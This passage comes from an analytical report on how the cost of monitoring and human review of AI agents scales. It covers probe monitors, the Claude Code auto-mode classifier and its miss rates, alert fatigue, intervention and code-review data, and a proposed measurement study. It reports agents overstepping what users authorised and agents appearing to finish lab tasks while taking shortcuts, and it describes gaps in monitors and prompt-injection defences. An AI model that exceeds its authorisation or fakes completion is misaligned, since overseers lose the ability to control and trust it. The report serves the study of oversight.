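| The probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| A simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |

The simple probe seems to be good value on short prompts but is useless on long ones, where it averages a small amount of harmful text with a great deal of harmless text. As agents take on longer tasks and leave longer records, a firm could keep paying almost nothing for a monitor that has stopped working, and could not detect the failure from the running cost. Training a probe on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues got similar results from better designs trained only on short prompts,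 which suggests that the extra expense is avoidable.

They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Flash only when the probe's result was inconclusive. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty is large enough that the two methods may be equally accurate.

When a cheaper monitor misses more, the savings have to be weighed against the harm it fails to catch. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to identify conversations in which a model's mistake could do serious damage. The probes were about a million times cheaper to run than language-model monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of these conversations and the best language model caught 55 per cent.

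Suppose a firm handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, and the language-model monitor costs half a cent per conversation. The firm pays $5,000 to find 550 of the high-stakes conversations instead of the 430 the free monitor would find, or about $42 for each extra one. The language-model monitor costs less overall if missing a high-stakes conversation does more than $42 of harm on average.

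### The classifier in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. In "auto mode", which became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company limits the cost. Actions that only read files, or edit files inside the project, skip the classifier. For everything else, a fast filter first gives a one-token yes or no, and the classifier reasons at length only about actions the filter flags. Both stages read nearly the same text, so the second gets most of it from the cache.

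The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes the record much shorter and cheaper to process. Anthropic also found that including the omitted material made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go:

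| Checks used | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. The miss rate for real oversteps is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

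Later tests give very different figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 per cent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. On a separate set of artificial attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. This also gives it more text to process.

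An outside test was much less favourable. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with deliberately ambiguous tasks in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8 per cent of harmless ones. It still missed 70 per cent among the kind of actions that go to the classifier, so the exemptions that save money explain only some of the misses. A miss rate measured on one set of tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. This account is second-hand and the test was designed to be hard, so it doesn't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

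Anthropic doesn't say what the classifier costs, only that it uses a "small number of extra tokens per tool call". Since August 2026, the company has not charged users on several plans for these tokens. A firm on one of those plans would calculate an overhead ratio of zero for this part of its monitoring, although Anthropic still pays for the computing.

The classifier also saves waiting time. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most false alarms therefore add one turn, which costs about 4 cents in the earlier example, compared with $7.50 for five minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour.

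### When alerts reach people

Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions a day, a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, and a person spends five minutes on each alert. The firm then has 1,000 false alarms a day, which take 83 hours to review, enough work for more than ten full-time reviewers. At $90 an hour, this costs $7,500 a day.

If the actions come from 20,000 runs like the one in the example, the agents cost $36,000 a day to run, and a cached Sonnet monitor that checks every turn costs about $10,200. The overhead ratio is 0.28 for the monitor alone and 0.49 with the reviewers. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, the monitor would cost the same, but the reviewers would cost $75,000 a day, more than twice as much as the agents.

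The daily review time is

H = N · f · t

where N is the number of actions, f is the false-alarm rate and t is the time each alert takes. For H to stay constant, f must fall in proportion to the growth in N. At ten million actions a day, 83 hours of review allows a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, and at a hundred million it allows 0.001 per cent.

Only a firm that can't add reviewers has to meet that demanding standard. If a firm can hire, its review time grows only in proportion to volume, as human checking generally does, unless the monitor becomes less accurate or each alert takes longer to review. Longer runs could slow each review, because a reviewer may have to read more of what came before an alert to understand it.

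Longer runs also get interrupted more often. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5 per cent of harmless 50-action runs and 39 per cent of harmless 500-action runs will contain at least one.

Reviewers also have to find the real alerts among the false ones. If ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor catches eight, the reviewers get 1,008 alerts, of which 1,000 are false. A reviewer who handles 96 alerts in an eight-hour day has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing at least one real alert. Srikumar and Nguyen write that people who monitor computer networks for intrusions already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71 per cent of them report burnout.

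Published detection rates can be misleading here, because researchers often allow far more false alarms than a firm could review. Pramod and colleagues allow up to 10 per cent of harmless runs to be flagged when they measure detection. At that limit, the firm with 20,000 runs a day would get about 2,000 false alarms a day, which would take 167 hours to review. The firm could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then catch a smaller share of harmful runs than the published rate.

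Another option is to have a second model sort the alerts before people see them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on security alerts. In one group of systems, adding a Gemini model lowered the share of real attacks detected from 53 per cent to between 30 and 41 per cent, so the reviewers' lighter workload came partly from discarding genuine alerts. But in a system with better detection before the sorting stage, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day and kept all 25 of the attacks already detected. A cheaper model, flash-lite, cut false alarms only to 6.7 a day and lost one of the attacks. At five minutes an alert, the better model saves about 17 more minutes of review a day than flash-lite, which may or may not cover its higher price, though the lost attack could easily matter more than the extra review time.

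OpenAI appears to have kept its alerts rare. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to people for review, many of them from its own deliberate tests. That is at most 0.01 per cent of runs. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take the same 83 hours as in the example, but over five months instead of one day. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every problem its employees had reported independently. But employees can only report problems they notice, so the number of harmful runs that both they and the monitor missed is unknown.

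## What deployment data show about human oversight

Developers and researchers have begun to publish data on how often people step in while agents work and how many of the agents' changes people review. In several of the best datasets, both figures are falling relative to the amount of work the agents do. Agents may need less supervision than before, which would count against the hypothesis, or people may be supervising them too little.

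Suppose an agent makes an average of six mistakes per session and its user catches 90 per cent of them. The user intervenes 5.4 times and misses 0.6 mistakes. If interventions later fall to 3.3, the agent may be making only 3.7 mistakes, with the user still catching 90 per cent and missing about 0.4. Or the agent may still be making six, with the user catching 55 per cent and missing 2.7. The number of interventions is the same in both cases, but the user misses about seven times as many mistakes in the second.

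Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that average interventions per session among the company's own Claude Code users fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This supports the explanation that users intervened less because Claude needed less correction, since the success rate would be unlikely to double if they had merely stopped paying attention. But Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded, so a mistake that surfaced a week later wouldn't count. The intervention figure also covers all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks.

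Anthropic also did not report how long each intervention took. If each one took 64 per cent longer in December than in August, intervention time per session would be unchanged. That could happen if, as METR expects, the remaining failures are more complex.

### Experience and task difficulty

Users of Claude Code give it more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40 per cent. New users interrupt about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next), and experienced users about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

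These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, not different models, so they can't show how oversight changes with capability. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start. The Decoder considers the rise in interruptions small, and many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. About 32 per cent supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happen because Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares also hold for experienced users, such users correct Claude or give it missing information in only about 3 per cent of turns.

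The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

Data on agents that Anthropic's customers build bear more directly on the per-task version of the hypothesis. Claude estimated that a person was involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

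Complex tasks can get more human attention in total even though a smaller share of their calls involves a person. If a simple task takes ten calls and a complex one takes 100, the number of calls with a person involved rises from 8.7 to 67, which is nearly proportional to the total number of calls (an elasticity of 0.89). These figures measure the oversight people gave, not how much the tasks needed. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, some of the oversight that people didn't give might have been useful.

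Claude stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches. Answering takes the user's time, so counting only the times people interrupt Claude understates the human work that harder tasks require.

### Plans get more scrutiny than commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. The high approval rate could be sensible if nearly all the commands are harmless. The company's experiment with paid testers provides stronger evidence of inattention. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, even though the later commands were just as dangerous.

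Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off, which avoids the prompts altogether. Auto mode became the default in August, and its classifier has probably replaced many human approvals since then, whether or not the agents became safer.

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the classifier. This suggests that replacing some human approval with an automated check needn't increase harm. But the comparison leaves out sessions that were never flagged, and people who chose the classifier may have been doing different work. Anthropic published the comparison while explaining why the classifier should be the default.

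A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, or 40 minutes for a typical session of four turns, so most users probably don't read it all.

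In the same study, each prompt set off about 12 actions in sessions with expert users and five in sessions with novices. If an expert's time costs twice as much as a novice's and both take equally long to write a prompt, the expert costs 17 per cent less per action. But experts also do different kinds of work. With the type of work, its value and several other factors held constant, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with only 9 per cent more actions per prompt, or 41 per cent more from bottom to top. On that estimate, the expert costs 42 per cent more per action. Neither estimate accounts for quality, which favours experts because their sessions succeed more often.

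The estimated value of an average session rose by 27 per cent over the seven months, so total oversight costs grew faster than total value only if the cost per session rose by more than that. Anthropic doesn't report those costs. It also left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and the part people are least likely to be watching.

People may also do more of their supervision before the agent starts. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes between steering an agent beforehand, monitoring it while it works and auditing what it did. If a user spends an hour writing better instructions and so avoids three interruptions, the intervention count falls but the total effort may not.

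Passi and Singh base their account on fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In some cases, an agent seemed to have completed a task, but the team found on closer review that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A user who looked only at the result would have had no reason to intervene. The number of interventions also doesn't show whether users understood the system, could see what it was doing and had real control over it, the three conditions that Passi and Singh argue are necessary for effective intervention.

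### Longer tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for tasks close to the limit of what agents can do. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

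This doesn't establish the per-task version of the claim. A longer task gives people more opportunities to intervene, so more long tasks will include an intervention even if agents need help at a constant rate. If half of six-hour tasks need help and the chance is the same in every hour, 11 per cent of one-hour tasks and 75 per cent of 12-hour tasks will need it. The average number of interventions then grows in proportion to task length, an elasticity of 1. To establish a higher elasticity, OpenAI would have to show that longer tasks need more frequent or longer interventions. OpenAI also doesn't report whether anyone checked the tasks that had no interventions.

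OpenAI's figures on agent use are more informative about the by-share version. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model computing a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, in line with the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer, the median researcher would have to spend 30 per cent of the day supervising agents for oversight to cost as much as running them. At the 90th percentile, a whole day of supervision would cost only 29 per cent as much as the computing.

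Researchers' working hours are limited, so for the heaviest users, the human part of the overhead ratio has to fall as agent use grows, however much supervision the agents need. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Even if the researchers had done nothing but supervise, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

### When a company doubles its output

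The most detailed record of review comes from a single company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, agents or other AI tools had written about 90 per cent of pull requests, and review had changed a great deal:

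| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, and the company's total rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

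Human review still grew in absolute terms. The shares and the growth in volume together imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on 1.7 times as many, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The elasticity with respect to the number of pull requests is about 0.76 for human reviews and 0.45 for reviews with comments. Both are well below 1, but they measure the review the company did, which may be less than it needed.

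He and colleagues didn't measure reviewers' working hours. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, but most of that time may be waiting. If reading time per review also rose by 20 per cent, total reading time grew about 2.8-fold, slightly less than the number of pull requests. If reading time per review rose in line with the median size of pull requests, total reading time grew about fourfold, an elasticity of about 1.25. The data can't show which estimate is closer.

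He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes fell slightly, and the merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, once He and colleagues allowed for how busy the author was. These results are consistent with agents that need less human review, or with AI reviewers that make up for the loss of it.

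Reverts are a weak test, however, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change. If human reviewers catch 60 per cent of faults in the changes they review, a fall in the share of changes they review from 89 to 68 per cent raises the share of faults that get past them from 47 to 59 per cent. To keep the proportion of changes with undetected faults from rising, the code would need about a fifth fewer faults, or AI reviewers would have to catch the difference. He and colleagues had no data on defects found later, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

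The result also depends on whether the company wants to limit the proportion of changes that fail or the total number of failures. The proportion of pull requests that were reverts didn't rise, but He and colleagues estimate that the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold. A company that wanted to keep the number of failures constant would have needed better checking.

Spending on Claude Code, an execution cost, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. If review costs per pull request stayed the same, the overhead ratio would fall by about 90 per cent. But AI wrote a much smaller share of pull requests in July 2025, so much of the increase came from wider use. If that share rose from 10 to 90 per cent, spending per AI-written pull request rose by only about a third. The figures also omit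 Cursor, the other main coding tool, which the company stopped using in February 2026.

Even complete cost data wouldn't have shown how fast costs grow relative to capability. Anthropic released three major models during the study, but He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these releases from those of the company's growing use of AI. When they tested an imaginary release in August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

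### Review at other organisations

Public code shows a similar decline in review among the heaviest users of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related software from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal human review, a rate that stayed stable. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

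The drop was largest among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". Their review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. This group already received less review than other contributors, so part of the gap between the two groups reflects who the fleet operators are or the projects they work on. Those differences don't explain the further fall as easily. The review data don't include the errors that got through.

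AI reviewers haven't relieved developers of the burden of code review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. Human-only review didn't require that check. Developers who used AI for review still reported difficulties with the volume of reviews, though they may have adopted it because they already had too much to review.

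### More code than finished software

If people can't review or finish everything that agents produce, output should grow less at each later stage of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier. The combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents was:

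| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. A value this low means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified, single-stage version with equal weights and fixed human effort, output is

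(½ · x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

where x is the amount of AI-produced work relative to its starting level. Raising x to 2.8 increases output by 24 per cent, and raising it without limit increases output by only 26 per cent. Nearly all the benefit of extra code has gone by then, unless people can also do more at the next stage.

These results support the in-total version more than any other deployment data. If every pull request needs the same amount of review and value is proportional to the number of releases, review effort rises 2.5-fold while value rises 1.3-fold, an elasticity of 3.5. But each release may now contain more and so be worth more. The human effort at later stages also includes deciding what to build and getting it ready for users, so only some of the bottleneck is oversight. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how much time anyone spent on review.

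They also found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Some of the extra apps may not have been worth making. In that case, the value of agents' work could lag behind the cost of overseeing it even if review itself cost little.

### Keeping agents on a short lead

A firm can also hold down oversight costs by giving agents less to do on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. They found that 68 per cent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent depended mainly on human evaluation. Teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable, and an oversight budget would not include the value of the work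 they didn't delegate.

The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed considered the cost of running an agent negligible compared with that of having an expert, such as a doctor or a senior engineer, do the work. Even a brief check by such an expert could therefore cost more than running the agent. If a task costs $1 to run and an expert paid $150 an hour spends five minutes checking the result, the check costs $12.50, giving an overhead ratio of 12.5. ITPro's guess that tokens and licences still cost more than governance may leave out this checking time, which firms often count as ordinary work.

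The study ran between April and November 2025, and its survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. It describes the oversight of one generation of agents, so it can't show whether later ones needed more. But one team reported that newer models could break an existing agent, so it had to keep old models running alongside them. Better models can therefore add to governance overhead even when the agent's tasks get no harder.

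### Costs and errors in the same data

No dataset here combines the full cost of oversight with the harm that remains after it:

| Source | Oversight recorded | Errors or harm recorded | Version it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal sessions | Interventions, but not their length | Claude's own judgement of success | Per-task |
| Anthropic, flagged sessions | Manual approval or classifier | Serious harm, in flagged sessions only | None directly |
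| OpenAI | Whether anyone intervened | Success, as judged by a classifier | Per-task and by-share |
| He and colleagues | Who reviewed, and elapsed time | Reverts and later fixes | By-share and in-total |
| *Comprehension Audits* | Whether a person reviewed | None | None directly |
| Demirer and colleagues | None | None directly | In-total |
| Pan and colleagues | Steps before intervention, type of evaluation | None | By-share, at one point in time |

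Published figures on company spending don't show how much governance costs. McKinsey, which sells advice on managing AI projects, surveyed companies on their AI budgets but didn't separate governance from the cost of running models. HackerOne, which sells security testing, reported how many firms test regularly, but not what the testing costs or how much harm it prevents.

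## How the claim could be tested

To test the hypothesis, someone would have to record what each agent task cost to run, what it cost to check and which errors got through, then compare the results across task lengths and model releases. Firms already have much of this data.

### What to record for each task

| Record | Why it matters | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Length in skilled-human time | Shows how big the task was, however fast the agent worked | METR timed people on test tasks, and OpenAI estimates the length of its researchers' tasks |
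| Model version | Links the task to a level of capability | Usage and billing logs normally show it |
| Execution cost | Needed for the overhead ratio | He and colleagues had spending by developer, not by task |
| Monitor cost | Part of oversight cost | Whoever runs the monitor can work it out, but Anthropic doesn't publish its own |
| Reviewer minutes and wage | Often the largest part of oversight cost | Payrolls show wages; He and colleagues had elapsed time, not working time |
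| Permissions | Wider permissions raise the harm an error can do | Access-control systems hold them, though not always agent by agent |
| Errors found in review | Show what the checking achieved | Rejections, edits and review comments |
| Errors found later | Show what the checking missed | Reverts, in the case of code |

Data on reviewer time are the hardest to get. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms use approval logs to show that human approval is more than a formality. The logs would record how long people take to approve an agent's proposals and how often they edit or reject them. Approval times overstate the work, because a proposal that waits 40 minutes may get only two minutes of the reviewer's attention. Timing a random sample of reviews would correct for this.

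Hsu and colleagues write that many financial institutions struggle to say consistently which agents they have in production and what each is permitted to do. Under their proposal, a claim about an agent's reliability applies to one combination of model version, tools, credentials and controls, and can lapse when any of these changes materially. A cost study needs a similar rule. If a firm gives its agent a payment tool halfway through the study, researchers should analyse the later tasks separately.

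### A fixed set of tasks

Firms tend to give harder work to better models, so a rise in checking costs after an upgrade may come from the harder tasks rather than the model. Researchers can rule this out by giving every model the same tasks.

A workable set might contain 200 tasks, with 40 at each of five lengths: half an hour, one, two, four and eight hours of skilled human work. That makes 620 task-hours per model. At the earlier illustrative prices of $17.60 per task-hour to run the agent and $30 per task-hour to review its work, the study would cost about $29,500 per model, or $118,000 for four.

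A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as models improve, because the models eventually make too few mistakes on it to test a reviewer. Developers may also train models on the tasks if they become public. Researchers could add harder tasks with each release and keep at least half of the old ones, so that they can still compare each model with the one before it.

### The regression

With these records, researchers could fit

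log O = a + β·log t + γ·log T

where O is the cost of overseeing a task, t is the task's length and T is the model's time horizon. The coefficient β is the percentage by which the cost rises when the task is 1 per cent longer and the model stays the same. The coefficient γ is the percentage change when the model's horizon is 1 per cent longer and the task stays the same. It is probably negative, since a better model should need less correction on a given task.

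If a firm lengthens its tasks in proportion to its models' horizons, the elasticity of oversight cost is β + γ. With β = 1.3 and γ = −0.4, checking an eight-hour task would cost about 15 times as much as checking a one-hour task done by the same model, but only 6.5 times as much if the horizon also grew eightfold. A firm's ordinary records often show only the sum of the two coefficients, because its tasks and its models' horizons grow together. The fixed set separates them by giving every model both short and long tasks.

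Two hundred tasks would be enough to tell a β of 1.3 from a β of 1. The margin of error would be about 0.1, even if review costs for tasks of the same length typically differed from their average by a factor of two. Estimating γ is much harder, because four models give only four values of T, however many tasks each one does.

The slope also has to describe oversight at a constant residual risk. Randomly assigning some tasks to a more thorough review would show how quickly missed errors fall as spending rises, and so how much a firm would have to spend to meet a fixed standard. Adding the number of missed errors to the regression as another variable is less reliable, because firms spend more on checking the work that worries them most. High spending and many missed errors would then occur together, and careful checking could appear ineffective even if it reduces missed errors.

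### Four invented model generations

All the figures below are invented. Each generation of agents has twice the horizon of the last, and the firm gives it tasks as long as its horizon. An error that review misses does $500 of harm for each hour of task length. Doubling review spending cuts the harm from missed errors to a quarter.

| Generation | Task length and horizon | Execution cost | Oversight spending | Missed errors per 100 tasks | Missed harm per task | Spending plus missed harm | Spending needed to hold missed harm at $5 |
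|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | $4 | $20 | 1 | $5 | $25 | $20 |
| B | 2 hours | $7 | $32 | 2 | $20 | $52 | $64 |
| C | 4 hours | $12 | $50 | 3 | $60 | $110 | $173 |
| D | 8 hours | $20 | $80 | 4 | $160 | $240 | $453 |
| Fitted slope | | 0.77 | 0.66 | | | 1.09 | 1.49 |

The hypothesis looks false from the firm's accounts, because oversight spending rises with a slope of 0.66 and the ratio of oversight to execution cost falls from 5 to 4. If missed errors are counted as a cost, the slope is 1.09 and the ratio rises from about 6 to 12. Keeping the harm from missed errors at generation A's level would require a slope of about 1.5.

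The second-to-last slope is based on spending plus missed harm, which is the total cost of checking and of failing to check. The slope in the final column is based on the cost of the oversight a firm needs to meet a fixed standard. The hypothesis is about this second cost, but estimating it requires the experiment with more thorough reviews. If doubling the spending only halved the missed harm, the final slope would be 2.3.

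The price of an error matters just as much. If an error cost $250 per hour of task length instead of $500, the slope of spending plus missed harm would fall from above 1 to 0.94. Researchers should therefore fix this price, the standard of residual risk and the scale of capability before they see any results.

Real data would also scatter more around the fitted line. If costs typically differed from the line by 20 per cent, four generations would give a slope with a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.5, too wide to tell 1.09 from 0.7. Eight generations, each with twice the horizon of the last, would narrow the margin to about 0.1. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 131 days, collecting that data would take about two and a half years.

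### Checking that reviewers are still looking

If reviewers become less attentive during the study, the cost of oversight will seem to fall. Sentinel tasks, which contain deliberate errors, can reveal the drop in attention. Hsu and colleagues propose a similar check called habituation testing. The firm occasionally mixes an incorrect proposal in with the agent's real ones, records whether the reviewer catches it, and blocks the action before it takes effect. If the approval logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Their paper is a working draft that describes the test but reports no results.

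Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors in a month, their catch rate is about 80 per cent. If they also catch 24 real errors that month, there were probably about 30, so they missed about six. With only 50 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent, so they could have missed between three and 12. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own.

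### Prices, set-up costs and experience

When prices fall, the amount of checking can grow without spending more on it. If a monitor reads twice as many tokens each time the horizon doubles, while the price per token halves, the elasticity is 1 in tokens and 0 in money. A study should therefore record reviewer hours and tokens as well as dollars. Dollars are still the right unit for the by-share version, which compares two costs in money, but hours and tokens help show whether a change came from the amount of checking or its price. Tokens are also an imperfect unit, because a larger model uses more computing per token.

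Set-up costs can make governance seem to get cheaper over time. A firm might spend $200,000 setting up access controls and logging in its first year with agents, and another $100,000 on running costs. If running costs rise to $150,000 in the second year with no further set-up, total spending falls from $300,000 to $150,000 even though running costs have grown. The study should record the two separately and fit the slope to running costs. Tests that the firm repeats for every new model should count as running costs, even if the firm records them as set-up.

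People also get better at supervising agents with practice, and researchers could mistake that improvement for the effect of a better model. To separate the two, they could follow the same users across several releases, or give each new model to a random half of a firm's teams first. Suppose the teams with the new model cut their review time from 30 minutes a task to 24, while the teams still on the old model cut theirs from 30 to 27. Practice would then account for three of the six minutes saved and the new model for the other three. If the firm had upgraded every team at once, researchers might have credited the model with all six.

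### Counting interventions

Interventions are easier to count than reviewer minutes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures based on them. "HITL load" (for "human in the loop") is the total number of interventions across all the tasks an agent completes. Dividing it by the number of those tasks gives the average per task. "TCR@k" is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any.

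Kolluri and colleagues use these measures to compare defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The simplest agent asks for approval before every consequential action. The others track which data came from untrusted sources, and ask only when an action would violate a security policy. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the simplest agent had a HITL load of 48.2. Basic tracking lowered it to 32.4, and a more elaborate system called FIDES lowered it to 18.8. Prudentia, an agent that also plans its work around the policies, completed 59.1 per cent of tasks with no intervention, compared with 24.3 per cent for the simplest agent.

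An agent's design can therefore cut the number of interventions by more than half with the same model. It can also hide the effect of changing the model. With FIDES, the load was 18.8 for o3-mini and 36.8 for the newer o4-mini, although part of the difference may come from extra tasks that o4-mini completed. With Prudentia, o4-mini's load was 19.2. A firm that moved from o3-mini with FIDES to o4-mini with Prudentia would see little change in load, and might conclude that neither the model nor the design made any difference.

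Users can also make fewer interventions without saving any time. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list. The user can approve ten separate actions, or vouch for the email once and let the agent do the rest. If each approval takes 20 seconds and reading the email carefully takes just over three minutes, the number of interventions falls from ten to one, but the user spends about the same amount of time.

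No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would give it. They also considered only security, so the counts leave out any checking for the agent's own mistakes. A study of governance overhead could use the same measures but would also have to record the minutes each intervention took and the errors that got through.

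### What robotaxi staffing ratios leave out

Robotaxi companies have published a figure that resembles an overhead ratio. Cruise told CNBC (2023) that it had employed roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. At both companies, the assistants advise the car when it requests help but don't drive it.

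Each assistant at Waymo seems to support two to three times as many vehicles as one at Cruise did, but the ratios may not be comparable. Waymo's ratio includes its whole fleet, even parked and charging cars, whereas Cruise's may include only cars on the road. If half of Waymo's cars are on the road at a typical moment, it has one assistant for about every 21 cars on the road, which is close to Cruise's ratio.

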